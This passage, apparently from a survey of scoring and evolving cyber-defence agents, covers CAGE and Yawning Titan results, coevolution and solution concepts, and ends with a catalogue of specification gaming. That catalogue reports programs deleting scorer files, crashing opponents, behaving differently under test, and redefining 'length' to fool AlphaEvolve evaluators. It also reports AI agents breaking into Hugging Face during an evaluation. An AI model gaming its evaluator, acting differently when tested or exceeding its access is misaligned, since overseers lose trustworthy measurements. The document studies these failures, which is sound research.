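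The challenge's own rule doesn't show which defenders are better either. The sparse positive defenders lose more points per step than the densely trained ones on average (1.37 against 0.99), but their median loss is smaller (0.97 against 1.09). This pattern would fit a minority of sparse defenders that lose heavily when red reaches the server.

The defender trained on the dense score was also weak. It lost 0.99 points per step, or 99 points in a 100-step game, most of it from restores at 1 point each. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, trained a defender on the same rule, and it lost only about 16 points against the same attacker. That defender used a specially adapted design, whereas the 2026 experiments used default training settings. The MiniCAGE result therefore compares two scores under the same modest training, and is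 only weak evidence of how good a defender either score could produce.

### What a sparse score would do to an evolving population

None of these experiments tested evolution, so some of the findings may not carry over to it. In Yawning Titan, when red moves first, the dense negative score and the sparse positive score have the same ideal defender, one that ends every step with a clean network. Learners trained on the dense score found that defender less often than those trained on the sparse score. Evolution searches differently, so it might not have the same trouble.

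The effect of adding a constant to a score depends on the learner. The constant doesn't change which defender is best, but Bates and colleagues found that it initially had a large effect on PPO, because large errors in predicting future reward crowded out improvements to the defender's behaviour. Tournament selection would be unaffected in games of fixed length, since every candidate's total would change by the same amount.

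If fitness is the sparse positive score summed over a game, it equals the number of steps with no compromised machine. In an invented 100-step example, Agent D leaves one machine compromised throughout, while Agent E loses ten machines for 20 steps and then keeps the whole network clean. D scores 0 and E scores 80. The dense negative score gives D −100 and E −200, which reverses the ranking. Operators might prefer E if a single foothold lets an intruder steal data, or D if the ten machines run the payroll.

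If no candidate ever achieves a clean step, all the candidates tie at 0 and the population drifts because selection has no differences to act on. If one random candidate in 1,000 can clean the network, a run of 200 random candidates has only about an 18% chance of including at least one. Once one appeared, it would win every tournament against the rest. A dense score avoids the initial tie because a defender that loses 14 machines scores better than one that loses 15.

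Most gyms start each game with a clean or nearly clean network, which partly hides the problem. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why their sparse scores worked. A defender called in after a break-in would not have that advantage.

The nearest evidence comes from a version of Yawning Titan in which blue rarely receives the sparse positive score. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, removed the decoys and let blue move first. Red then attacks after blue has acted, so the network can be clean at the end of a step only if red does nothing, which happens 10% of the time. A perfect defender scores about 10 points in 100 steps, and one that never acts scores about 0.11. A defender that falls behind scores almost nothing until it has restored every compromised machine, which is slow because it can restore only one per step while red usually takes another.

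| Machines | Compromised, sparse positive | Compromised, dense negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

The sparse score led only in the two smallest networks, partly because of the learning algorithm. After Bates and colleagues adjusted PPO and tuned its settings in the 2026 paper, all 25 defenders trained on the sparse positive score in the ten-machine network reached the optimum of 0.90.

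A designer evolving defenders on a sparse score could rank candidates by clean steps and break ties by compromised host-steps. The dense count of compromised host-steps would then guide the search while every candidate had zero clean steps, and would matter less once clean steps appeared. The designer could also start with a small network and enlarge it, as *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) suggests for reinforcement learning. These experiments have not shown that either method works for evolved defenders.

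### Actions that achieve nothing

A total score also may not show how few of a defender's actions do any good. Claypoole and colleagues examined the first- and third-placed entries in CAGE Challenge 2, both trained by reinforcement learning. They ran 1,000 games for each of nine combinations of attacker and game length, and compared each machine's true state before and after every action. Some important actions, by attackers as well as defenders, were ineffective between 40% and 99% of the time.

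About 56% of the winner's actions were Removes, the milder repair, but only about one Remove in 200 (0.26% of all the winner's actions) was used against an intruder it could evict. A useless Remove scores the same as doing nothing, though on a real network it could interrupt somebody's work.

About 65 to 70% of restores were unnecessary because red did not yet have full control of the machine, so a Remove, which carries no penalty, would have worked as well. The score deducts a point for each of these restores, so the fault lies with the defenders' training rather than the scoring rule.

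Red also wasted moves. Around 40 to 45% of its attempts to gain full control were on machines it already fully controlled, and after a failed attack it tended to repeat the attack on the same service. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given red full control immediately, but a more careful attacker might have learned to avoid them. The simulator also puts these free decoys on working machines, whereas Claypoole and colleagues say real defenders commonly use dedicated machines. Selection on this score would therefore probably favour decoys more than operators would. CAGE Challenge 4 partly corrects this by letting red check whether a service is a decoy.

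### From the simulator to a network

Bugs can change scores as well. *CybORG++* reports that on some machines in CAGE Challenge 2, the defender's observations often fail to show that the attacker has broken in. A heavier penalty would not help in those cases, because the defender cannot see the break-in.

Bates and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of two repairs to the simulator. One fixed an attack that had been failing on two user machines, and the other corrected an opening observation that wrongly showed every machine as already scanned. The winning entry had lost 13.76 points in 100 steps against B-line, but it lost 15.99 after retraining on the repaired version. When the researchers trained it on the old version, they got the old result again, so the repairs explain the difference.

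This doesn't prove that the winner had been exploiting a bug, because one repair gave red a working attack, which made the game harder. But the 2.2-point change is not far short of the roughly 3-point gap between the top two entries against the same attacker.

Even a simulator without bugs leaves out much of a real network. Hicks and colleagues drew on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists to distinguish two sources of error. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap comes from turning the simulated network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A designer could run real software on virtual machines and still have a large modelling gap, for example by telling the defender which machines are compromised. Participants called such information "magic" observations because no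 monitoring tool could supply it.

Turn-taking is one way the simulator differs from a real network, where attackers, users and defenders act at the same time, and a scan may take seconds while a restore takes much longer. Hicks and colleagues recommend giving actions realistic durations and avoiding turns where possible. They advise designers who keep turns to check how much a trained defender's results depend on the turn order. They also question the standard use of short games, since some intruders wait months before they attack.

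Hicks and colleagues' other main advice is to report which machines red attacked, how often and by what means, as well as the total score. The MiniCAGE experiment supports this, because the number of disruptions and the location of red's gains showed a trade-off that was not visible in the averages. They also recommend sparse scores, but this is not independent support for the experiments above, because Hicks and Bates wrote both papers and the guidance cites their own results.

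*SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to security and found that 17 of them modelled the task incorrectly. One example is a network defender that locks every account because its reward is misaligned. It also found that 44 of the papers did too little to measure how results varied between training runs, so readers could not tell whether a good score was due to luck.

*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a quantitative definition of fidelity for gyms, so designers have no standard way to measure how realistic one is. The practical test is to move a trained agent to a more realistic network. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments that moved agents from simulation to emulation, where real software runs on virtual machines. As few as 66% of these transfers succeeded.

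In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and then tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated users. An automated attacker worked through the network for two hours, and the defenders could shut down machines or isolate them from other parts of the network. The score combined the harm from the intrusion with the harm from lost service.

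One of the trained defenders consistently did better than a hand-written one that responded to every alert. The hand-written defender blocked the attacker effectively, but its indiscriminate shutdowns gave it a high total cost, much as Agent A's restores did. Five people experienced in reading security logs did the same job at the lowest total cost and handled false alarms better than any of the programs.

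## Scoring defenders against attackers that also evolve

Most of the experiments described so far used attackers that follow a fixed program, so a defender's score reflects how well it handles that particular program. If the attacker always takes the same route to the same server, a defender that watches only that route scores as well as one that watches the whole network, and better if a defender loses points for monitoring. Selection then has no reason to keep the defender that watches the whole network, although it is the one that could cope with an attacker that takes another route.

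Testing against several fixed attackers helps only partly. Kiely and colleagues found that one of the leading CAGE Challenge 2 defenders chose a different mix of actions against each attacker, and the differences matched how the attackers were built. A defender can therefore do well by recognising which of the known attackers it faces, which may help little against a new one.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) replaced the standard attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 with Wrecker, an attacker they wrote by hand that has the same actions but chooses them differently. When the standard attacker has full control of a machine and has not finished exploring from it, it uses half its moves to explore further. In the same situation, Wrecker uses 5% of its moves to explore and the rest to disrupt services. Wrecker also moves faster towards full control and returns more often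 to machines it already holds.

Average losses for two defenders trained by reinforcement learning rose about sixfold against Wrecker, from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL Expert. H-MARL Expert still lost fewer points than KEEP. Wrecker does more damage, so any defender would lose more against it, and the increase doesn't measure overfitting alone. Training a defender against Wrecker would show how much of the loss was avoidable.

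Competitive coevolution replaces the fixed attacker with a population of attackers that also evolves. Attackers that beat the current defenders leave more offspring, so a defender that watches only one route should soon meet an attacker that uses another.

### One generation

Suppose there are ten defenders and ten attackers. The evaluator pairs them up, plays the games and records each result for both sides. In the simplest case one side's loss is the other's gain, so the attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed. The program combines each candidate's results into a fitness, for instance by averaging. It then selects parents by tournament within each population, applies mutation and crossover, and pairs the new defenders with the new attackers.

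The two sides can also take turns evolving. O'Reilly and colleagues give an example algorithm in which the attackers evolve against the current defenders, and then the defenders evolve against the updated attackers.

The designer has to decide which attackers each defender faces. With one-against-one pairing, each defender faces a single attacker, so populations of ten defenders and ten attackers need only ten pairings per generation. But a mediocre defender that faces a weak attacker can outrank a good one that faces a strong attacker. All-against-all pairing removes this luck by matching every defender with every attacker, but it needs 100 pairings. With populations of 100, one-against-one needs 100 pairings and all-against-all needs 10,000.

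O'Reilly and colleagues also describe arrangements in between, such as a grid where each square holds an attacker and a defender that play only their neighbours. On a ten-by-ten grid with wrapped edges, a generation takes 500 pairings if each defender plays the attackers on its own square and the four adjoining ones.

Even all-against-all pairing measures a defender only against the attackers in the current generation, so an unchanged defender's fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

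### Four meanings of "best"

Once each defender has several results, the designer needs a solution concept, which is a rule for deciding which defenders count as best. The table shows invented scores for three defenders against three attackers, where higher is better for the defender.

| Defender | Attacker R1 | Attacker R2 | Attacker R3 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
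| D2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 4.33 | 2 |

O'Reilly and colleagues name four solution concepts, and on this table they give four different answers.

Maximising expected utility means choosing D1, which has the highest mean, but this choice depends on counting R1 and R2 as separate attacks. They get the same result against every defender, so they could be two copies of one attack. If the designer removes R2 as a duplicate, D3 has the highest mean at 5.5, while D1 falls to 4.5 and D2 stays at 4. Duplicates are normal in a coevolving population because successful attackers multiply. The mean weights each attack by its number of copies in the current population, which may be very different from how often the operators' network will face it.

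D2 has the best worst case because it never scores below 4, and duplicates don't affect this choice. Selecting on the worst case might suit operators who could survive any number of small intrusions but not one large one. But if the simulator contained a fourth attack that no defender could resist, every defender would have a worst case of 0 and the rule could not rank them.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, such that neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. No single defender in the table belongs to one, because the attacker always has a reason to switch, or the defender does. The equilibrium instead picks a defender at random for each game, D1 with probability 7/16 and D3 with probability 9/16. Against R1 or R2 the average is

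(7/16 × 9) + (9/16 × 2) = 81/16, or about 5.06

and against R3 it is (7/16 × 0) + (9/16 × 9), which is also 81/16. This mixture guarantees a higher average than D2's 4, whatever the attacker does. It guarantees only the average, though. An attacker that always used R3 would hold the defender to 0 in seven games out of sixteen. The guarantee also fails if the attacker can find out which defender is running before choosing an attack, and the operators' staff would have two defenders to maintain.

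Pareto selection treats each attacker as a separate aim. It keeps all three defenders, because each of them beats each of the others against at least one attacker, and leaves operators to choose among them. As with the six aims discussed earlier, it rules out fewer defenders as the number of attackers grows. If two defenders' results against ten attackers were independent and never tied, the chance that one defender beat the other against all ten would be about 0.2%.

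The games and the scoring rule are the same in all four cases. Whether the operators end up with D1, D2 or a mixture depends on how much they fear a rare disaster compared with steady, minor damage. That preference is part of their goal, so a designer who takes the average because the code already does so makes that decision for the operators.

### Rising scores and standing still

With the scores in the same table, coevolving populations can cycle. Suppose every attacker is currently R1. D1 scores 9 against R1, so D1 takes over the defenders. But D1 scores 0 against R3, so R3 takes over the attackers. D3 scores 9 against R3, so it replaces D1. D3 scores 2 against R1, so R1 replaces R3, and D1 then replaces D3.

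The defenders' score over this sequence is 9, 0, 9, 2, 9. The last defender is the same as the first, even though the rise from 0 to 9 would look like rapid learning to an operator. D2 has the best worst-case score but never appears, because it is never the best defender against whichever single attacker is common at the time. If both sides improve at the same rate, however, the score stays flat while the defenders get better.

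O'Reilly and colleagues call this failure "cycling". They list "forgetting" as another failure, in which a population loses its ability to beat an opponent. Here the defenders lose this ability against R1 when D3 takes over, because no attacker is using R1 and so nothing rewards the skill.

A common remedy for both is an archive, a store of past opponents that current candidates must also face. With R1 and R3 in the archive and equal weight on each, D3 has the highest mean and the circling stops. Under the worst-case rule, it would stop at D2. But an archive requires more games. If a program with ten defenders stored one attacker per generation, the archive alone would require 200 pairings per generation by the twentieth, twice as many as the current attackers require. The archive also contains only attacks that evolution has already found. If the encoding is too simple to express a defence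 against both R1 and R3, no archive can produce one, though it can at least show the designer that the skill is missing.

A candidate is overspecialised when it beats some opponents and neglects the rest, as D1 does. Averaging encourages this when the neglected opponents are few. Grid pairing can help because different attackers may survive in different parts of the grid, alongside defenders adapted to them. The population then contains several specialists, and someone still has to combine them or choose one. Selecting by worst-case score addresses overspecialisation more directly but has the weakness described above.

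The remaining failure, disengagement, occurs when one side becomes so strong that every contest has the same result. If all ten attackers lose to all ten defenders, the candidates tie and both populations drift, like the variants of Agent A that all scored 0. Keeping some weaker opponents can make the candidates' scores differ again, but the designer has to judge how weak those opponents should be, and some games are played against attackers that the operators may not worry about. If one side is ahead because the gym gives it better actions, weaker opponents only hide the imbalance.

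None of these remedies changes the scoring rule. If no evolved attacker can keep control of a machine that is constantly restored, coevolution will still rank Agent A as the best defender, even though 40% of requests keep failing.

### Coevolved teams in CAGE Challenge 4

Hemberg and colleagues tested coevolution on the drone-base network of CAGE Challenge 4. They extended the gym so that the attackers (red) could also evolve, and set six of them against the five defenders. They gave the evolving attackers extra information, such as how many servers they had discovered. For comparison, they also evolved each side alone against a fixed opponent.

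They used the small runs described earlier, with ten candidates per population, and repeated each run six times. Coevolution used all-against-all pairing with two games per pair, so a generation took 200 games instead of 20, and a 20-generation run took about 4,000 instead of 400. They call their solution concept "Mean Expected Utility", which is the rule that picks D1 in the invented table.

The fixed attacker was a poor test. In every run, at least one random blue team in the first generation already scored 0, the highest possible score, perhaps partly because the game lasted 75 steps instead of the challenge's 500. Selection could spread such teams through the population, and with the table encodings the average score also converged on 0, but selection could not favour anything better. Red teams that evolved against a fixed defender kept improving.

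When both sides evolved, their scores fluctuated, with lower peaks and shallower troughs. Blue teams with one of the table encodings rarely reached a score of 0. The scores of red and blue teams encoded as program code showed signs of oscillating. The best candidate always survived, but the best score could still fall because the candidate's opponents changed.

The two groups of blue teams faced different attackers, so their scores are not on a common scale, and the lower peaks do not show that coevolution produces worse defenders. A score of 0 is weak evidence of skill when random teams can stop the same attacker. The experiment also does not show that the coevolved teams are more robust, because Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any of the evolved teams against opponents from outside the run. The experiment shows how the scores behave, but finding out which defenders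 are better would require testing both groups against attackers that neither has met. The plots also omit the variation between the six runs, so it is hard to tell how regular the fluctuations are.

The experiment also compared controller designs, and the researchers report that code scored an order of magnitude better than tables. Giving each team member its own controller improved training scores for tables but made no notable difference for code.

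One version replaced random mutation with a language model. The program sent the model a candidate's Python code with instructions to alter it, and put the reply back into the population. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal:

- With only the code and a request to mutate it, the model typically inserted functions that did not exist.
- After the researchers added the grammar, the syntax improved, but the model made only small changes, such as altering a variable.
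- When they asked for expansions, it added new conditions, but the result made little sense as a defence or an attack.
- They got sensible changes once they also told the model to consider itself a cyber security expert.

GPT-3.5 produced 4,552 mutations, of which 92% were valid, and a smaller model, Phi-4, produced 266, of which 99% were valid. But valid mutations did not necessarily improve performance. Red teams evolved against the fixed defender scored lower with language-model mutation than with random mutation, and under coevolution both sides scored lower with language-model mutation. These are old models and newer ones might do better, but changes that look plausible may not be useful.

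### DefendIt, a game small enough to study

A run of 4,000 games may be too short to show what coevolution can do. In *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt*, Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues (2023) used runs of two million, which was feasible because their game is much simpler than a cyber gym.

In DefendIt, an attacker and a defender compete for ten resources over 40 time steps. Each side decides in advance when it will try to take each resource, so a strategy is a string of 400 ones and zeros. Neither side sees the other's moves. If only one side moves on a resource, that side becomes its owner. If both or neither move, the owner stays the same. A side earns the value of each resource for every step it owns it. Each move has a cost, and a side that exceeds its budget loses its earnings and scores minus the number of moves it made.

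Their algorithm selects pairs consisting of one defender and one attacker. It draws two pairs at random and copies the first if it dominates the second, which requires both of the following:

- The first defender does at least as well against the first attacker as the second defender would.
- The first attacker does at least as well against the first defender as the second attacker would.

Otherwise it copies the second pair. Each comparison takes three games, so filling a population of ten takes 30, compared with 100 for all-against-all pairing.

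The rule doesn't always identify a better pair. In the invented table, neither D1 with R1 nor D3 with R3 dominates the other, because in both pairs the attacker loses badly to a defender that the other attacker could beat. When neither pair dominates, the program keeps whichever it drew second.

Lehre and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any strategy can reach a given score against one fixed opponent is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for large games. They therefore could not measure how far their defenders fell short of the best possible. Instead, they stored the best attackers and defenders from each algorithm after every 10,000 games. They scored each later population by finding each member's worst result against all the opponents stored so far, then taking the best of these. This puts different algorithms, and different moments in the same run, on a shared scale,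 which scores against current opponents cannot do.

On this scale, an algorithm that evolved a single attacker and a single defender did significantly better for the first 20,000 games than one that used a population of 500. The two then performed about equally, and after about 50,000 games the population was significantly better. A designer who stopped after 4,000 games of DefendIt would have picked the algorithm that did worse in the long run, though game counts don't transfer directly from DefendIt to CAGE.

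The stored opponents are a better test than the current population, but they aren't a held-out test, because they come from the algorithms under comparison. A weakness that none of them ever exploited would stay hidden.

The runs also show that steady scores can hide continuing change. Early on, both sides contested resources in no clear pattern. By generation 647 the typical score had levelled off and a pattern had emerged. The two sides no longer competed for the most valuable resources, took turns with the middling ones and competed directly for the least valuable. Scores within the populations still shifted from one generation to the next. Lehre and colleagues animated the strategies to find out what was happening, and admit that a clear analysis of them "defies the authors".

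The right mutation rate also depended on the opponent. When both sides had a small budget, most defenders stayed within budget only if mutation changed fewer than about 0.44 bits per strategy on average. This limit rose to 0.60 for the same defenders when the attacker had the largest budget. A mutation rate that works at the start of an arms race may therefore be wrong later.

### Adding one best answer at a time

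The double-oracle method avoids cycling more systematically. Each side keeps a growing list of strategies. The program computes the Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to the two lists, then finds each side's best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture. It adds any new strategies to the lists and repeats until there are none to add.

Applied to the invented table, with D1 and R1 as the starting lists, it works as follows:

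1. D1 is already the best response to R1. The best response to D1 is R3, so the attacker's list becomes R1 and R3.
2. With only D1 to play against, the attacker always uses R3. The best response to R3 is D3, which joins the defender's list.
3. The equilibrium of D1 and D3 against R1 and R3 is the 7/16 and 9/16 mixture. D2 would average only 4 against the attacker's side of it, and R2 does no better than R1, so the process stops.

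Simple coevolution would have replaced D1 with D3 and started another cycle. Here both stay on the list, and the equilibrium determines how often to use each.

According to *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), the method converges to a Nash equilibrium of the full game if every best response is exact. Finding an exact best response is intractable in a realistic network, so researchers train an approximate one by reinforcement learning. *CyGym* (2025) explains that even this is hard when an agent can act on any combination of machines in a single step. Thirty machines already allow more than a billion combinations. *CyGym* therefore uses a learned estimate of each combination's value to search among the promising ones. With approximate responses, the process may stop even though a better attack exists, because the learner failed to find it.

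*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) applies the double-oracle method to defenders trained by deep reinforcement learning, with two changes. First, several learning methods can supply responses, so researchers can compare approaches to cyber defence within one game. Second, potential-based rewards speed up training, which takes a lot of computation because every round needs new best responses. These rewards give an agent a bonus for moving to a more promising state and an equal penalty for moving back, so they guide learning without changing which behaviour is best.

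That second change would probably do little for evolution. If fitness is the plain sum of the rewards, the bonuses and penalties along the way cancel, leaving only the difference between the values of the first and last states. Designers commonly set the last state's value to zero. Every candidate that starts from the same state then gets the same adjustment, so it cannot change which candidate wins a tournament.

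*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a conference poster, gives some results for a BAE Systems framework that also uses multiple response oracles. It measures exploitability, which is how much red gains by switching from its current attacks to the ones the defender handles worst. In the invented table, if red is using R1 against D1, it gains 9 by switching to R3, so D1's exploitability is 9. D2's exploitability is 0.

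| Gym | Method that trained red | Exploitability before | Exploitability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

Exploitability fell a long way in both gyms, though their scales are unrelated. Miles treats a figure of zero or below as the desired outcome, because red could find no better attack. But a true best response can never do worse than red's current attacks, since red could keep using them. The −12.50 therefore means that the newly trained attacker was weaker than the attacks red already had. The figure doesn't show whether the defender had become very hard to beat or PPO had searched badly. Using several different methods to search for the best attack would reduce the risk that a defender looks strong only because the attacker is weak.

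## Evolved programs that met the score and missed the purpose

A weak attacker can make an ordinary defender look strong. Evolution can also produce programs that score well but fail at the job, and researchers have shared stories about them for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 90 first-hand accounts through researchers' mailing lists and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

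The collection shows what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. Its organisers asked for surprises and picked the best ones, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Researchers also could not submit exploits they had failed to notice. Some of the 32 cases are pleasant surprises rather than failures, such as an evolved table that somebody built and used for nearly two decades. Lehman and colleagues think that selecting for the wrong thing is probably the most common way evolution surprises its users, but they base this on experience and did not measure it.

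The older cases involve robots, games and program repair. The defence agents described alongside them are invented.

### Doing exactly what the score rewards

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed for a short time, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims then gave each creature time to settle before scoring began.

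Repairing a fitness function can open another loophole. Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, and some very tall creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw heavy heads on long poles. They toppled head first and swung their feet into the air, which raised the scored block without a jump.

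GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution, using the number of tests a candidate passes as its fitness. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Wilkerson and Tauritz's sorting score, which also required that no item go missing, would have penalised this program. In another project the score limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none. The researchers dealt with such cases by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

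Sometimes the fitness function omits a requirement that no expert would think to write down. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that did twice as well as two kinds of design previously identified as probably the best. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Several of these cases have close equivalents in defence:

- **The empty list.** The silent detector that won on accuracy could also win if fitness were the share of alerts that are correct. It has no wrong alerts, and a careless program might give it 100%.
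- **The sleeping program.** Suppose a rule limits how many restores a defender may start. A defender could start one restore on each machine and never finish it, so that the attacker has nothing to take over and users have nothing to work on.
- **The thick lens.** A defender could keep every intruder out by asking staff to approve 10,000 connections a day, if nobody had thought to limit the number of requests.

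### Damaging the scorer or the opponent

In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran, and the fitness function gave full marks when they were missing.

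The deletion gave a perfect score to the candidate that made it and to its peers that ran afterwards, so selection did not favour the deletion. Selection stopped working because all the candidates tied. A single bad candidate can therefore ruin a run in one generation, long before it could take over the population.

Programs can also raise their scores by crashing their opponents. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format allowed moves extremely far from the centre. Selection favoured making such a move early because it won many games. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Lehman and colleagues record no change to the rules.

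A defender could disrupt its own scoring through a routine action. Suppose the evaluator counts break-ins from the logs on each machine. Restoring a machine to a clean copy also wipes its log, so a defender that restored after every break-in would lose no points for them. The score would then favour frequent restores, as with Agent A, but for a different reason.

Crashes are a particular risk when a score consists only of penalties, as in CAGE Challenge 4, where the highest possible total is 0. If a game crashed at step 3 of 500 and the evaluator added up the penalties so far, the defender that caused the crash would outscore almost any defender that played to the end. To prevent this, the evaluator would need to give a crashed game the worst possible score.

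The damage a candidate can do depends partly on its encoding. If the grammar can only build short rules about hosts and connections, no candidate can delete a file. The table encoding is even safer, though a table can still select a legal action that crashes the simulator.

### Behaving differently under test

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space in a simulated world. They have no explicit fitness function, but programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, and the organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, without the effect of faster copying, and so tried to block every mutation that increased the copying rate.

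Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise again.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria changed the test to draw its inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria succeeded by tracking copying rates along each family line in the main population and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster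 than its ancestors.

This failure needs two environments that favour opposite behaviour. Selection in a single gym would not favour behaving differently in tests, but adding an audit could change that. Suppose fitness is the number of compromised host-steps in randomly generated networks, and the audit uses one fixed network to reject any defender that fails more than 5% of requests. A defender that restores constantly, except when it sees the audit network's machine names, would pass the audit and win the tournaments. Even if the audit network were random too, a defender that played a random half of its games recklessly would still pass a single audit half the time.

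A candidate can also exploit a regular pattern in the test, even when there is no audit. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes to tell food from poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. The researchers found that they had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its last choice. Randomizing the order solved the problem. Likewise, if a gym's attacker always struck at step 10, a defender could restore the right machine at step 11 without reading any alerts.

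AI agents can act on the scoring process without having evolved to do so. In July 2026, agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### Faults in the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. An aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low mechanical stress. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

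The evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bug, so the simulator came under suspicion. It stored the braking force as a number with a maximum size, and larger values rolled over to zero. The evolved software braked so hard that the simulator sometimes recorded zero force, and therefore no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt later developed the idea of using evolution to find bugs in software.

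Lehman and colleagues describe several other exploits of this kind:

| Project | What evolved | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sims: swimming creatures | Rapid twitches that built up calculation errors and gave the creature free energy | Patched the simulator |
| Sims: jumping creatures | Creatures that knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision error and threw them into the air | Patched the simulator |
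| Cheney and colleagues: soft robots | Bodies with so few cells that the simulator used long time steps, let them sink into the ground and then pushed them out | Raised the minimum size, added damping and adjusted the time steps |
| NERO: a video game | A wiggle that let robots walk up vertical walls | Closed the loophole |
| University of Freiburg: the Atari game Q\*bert | A sequence of moves after which the game kept awarding points without starting the next level | No change recorded |

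The Q\*bert exploit raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, but its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. Long use by many people therefore doesn't show that a simulator is free of exploits.

Correcting a fitness function may take many rounds. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had checked carefully. Evolution placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

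A defence simulator could fail in the same way as Feldt's. If it used a 16-bit counter to add up the steps each host spent compromised, the count would return to zero at 65,536. A defender that left 1,024 hosts compromised for 64 steps would then get a perfect score. CAGE Challenge 2 has a real but less extreme bug of this kind, which can leave compromised hosts unpenalised.

Testing on real equipment does not fully solve the problem. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two signal frequencies. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on peculiarities of that chip. A defender evolved on one real test network might similarly depend on how fast its servers restart.

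An implausibly good result can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work. The researchers expected to find a fault in the fitness calculation, but the solution passed every possible test case. It relied on the order in which the system evaluated the rules. The researchers could confirm that it worked because the problem was small enough to test completely, but nobody can test a defender against every possible attack.

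### When a language model writes the mutations

Most of the classic exploits came from random changes to code or numbers. In newer systems, a language model writes the changes. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, and the user usually supplies the evaluator.

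AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines, so it can find more solutions and presumably more ways to exploit the score.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They report that gaming the score was a frequent failure, although AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluator. In one user's experiment, the evolved program defined its own type of list and redefined "length" for it, so an evaluator checking the list's length would get whatever value the program supplied.

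Before each experiment, another AI agent checked the set-up for known loopholes. It caught many common ones, but others still appeared during the runs, and one user said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". Users typically started a short run, watched what happened, corrected the set-up and started again. The study supports the claim that gaming is common among these users, but it doesn't report how many of the 2,300 experiments involved it.

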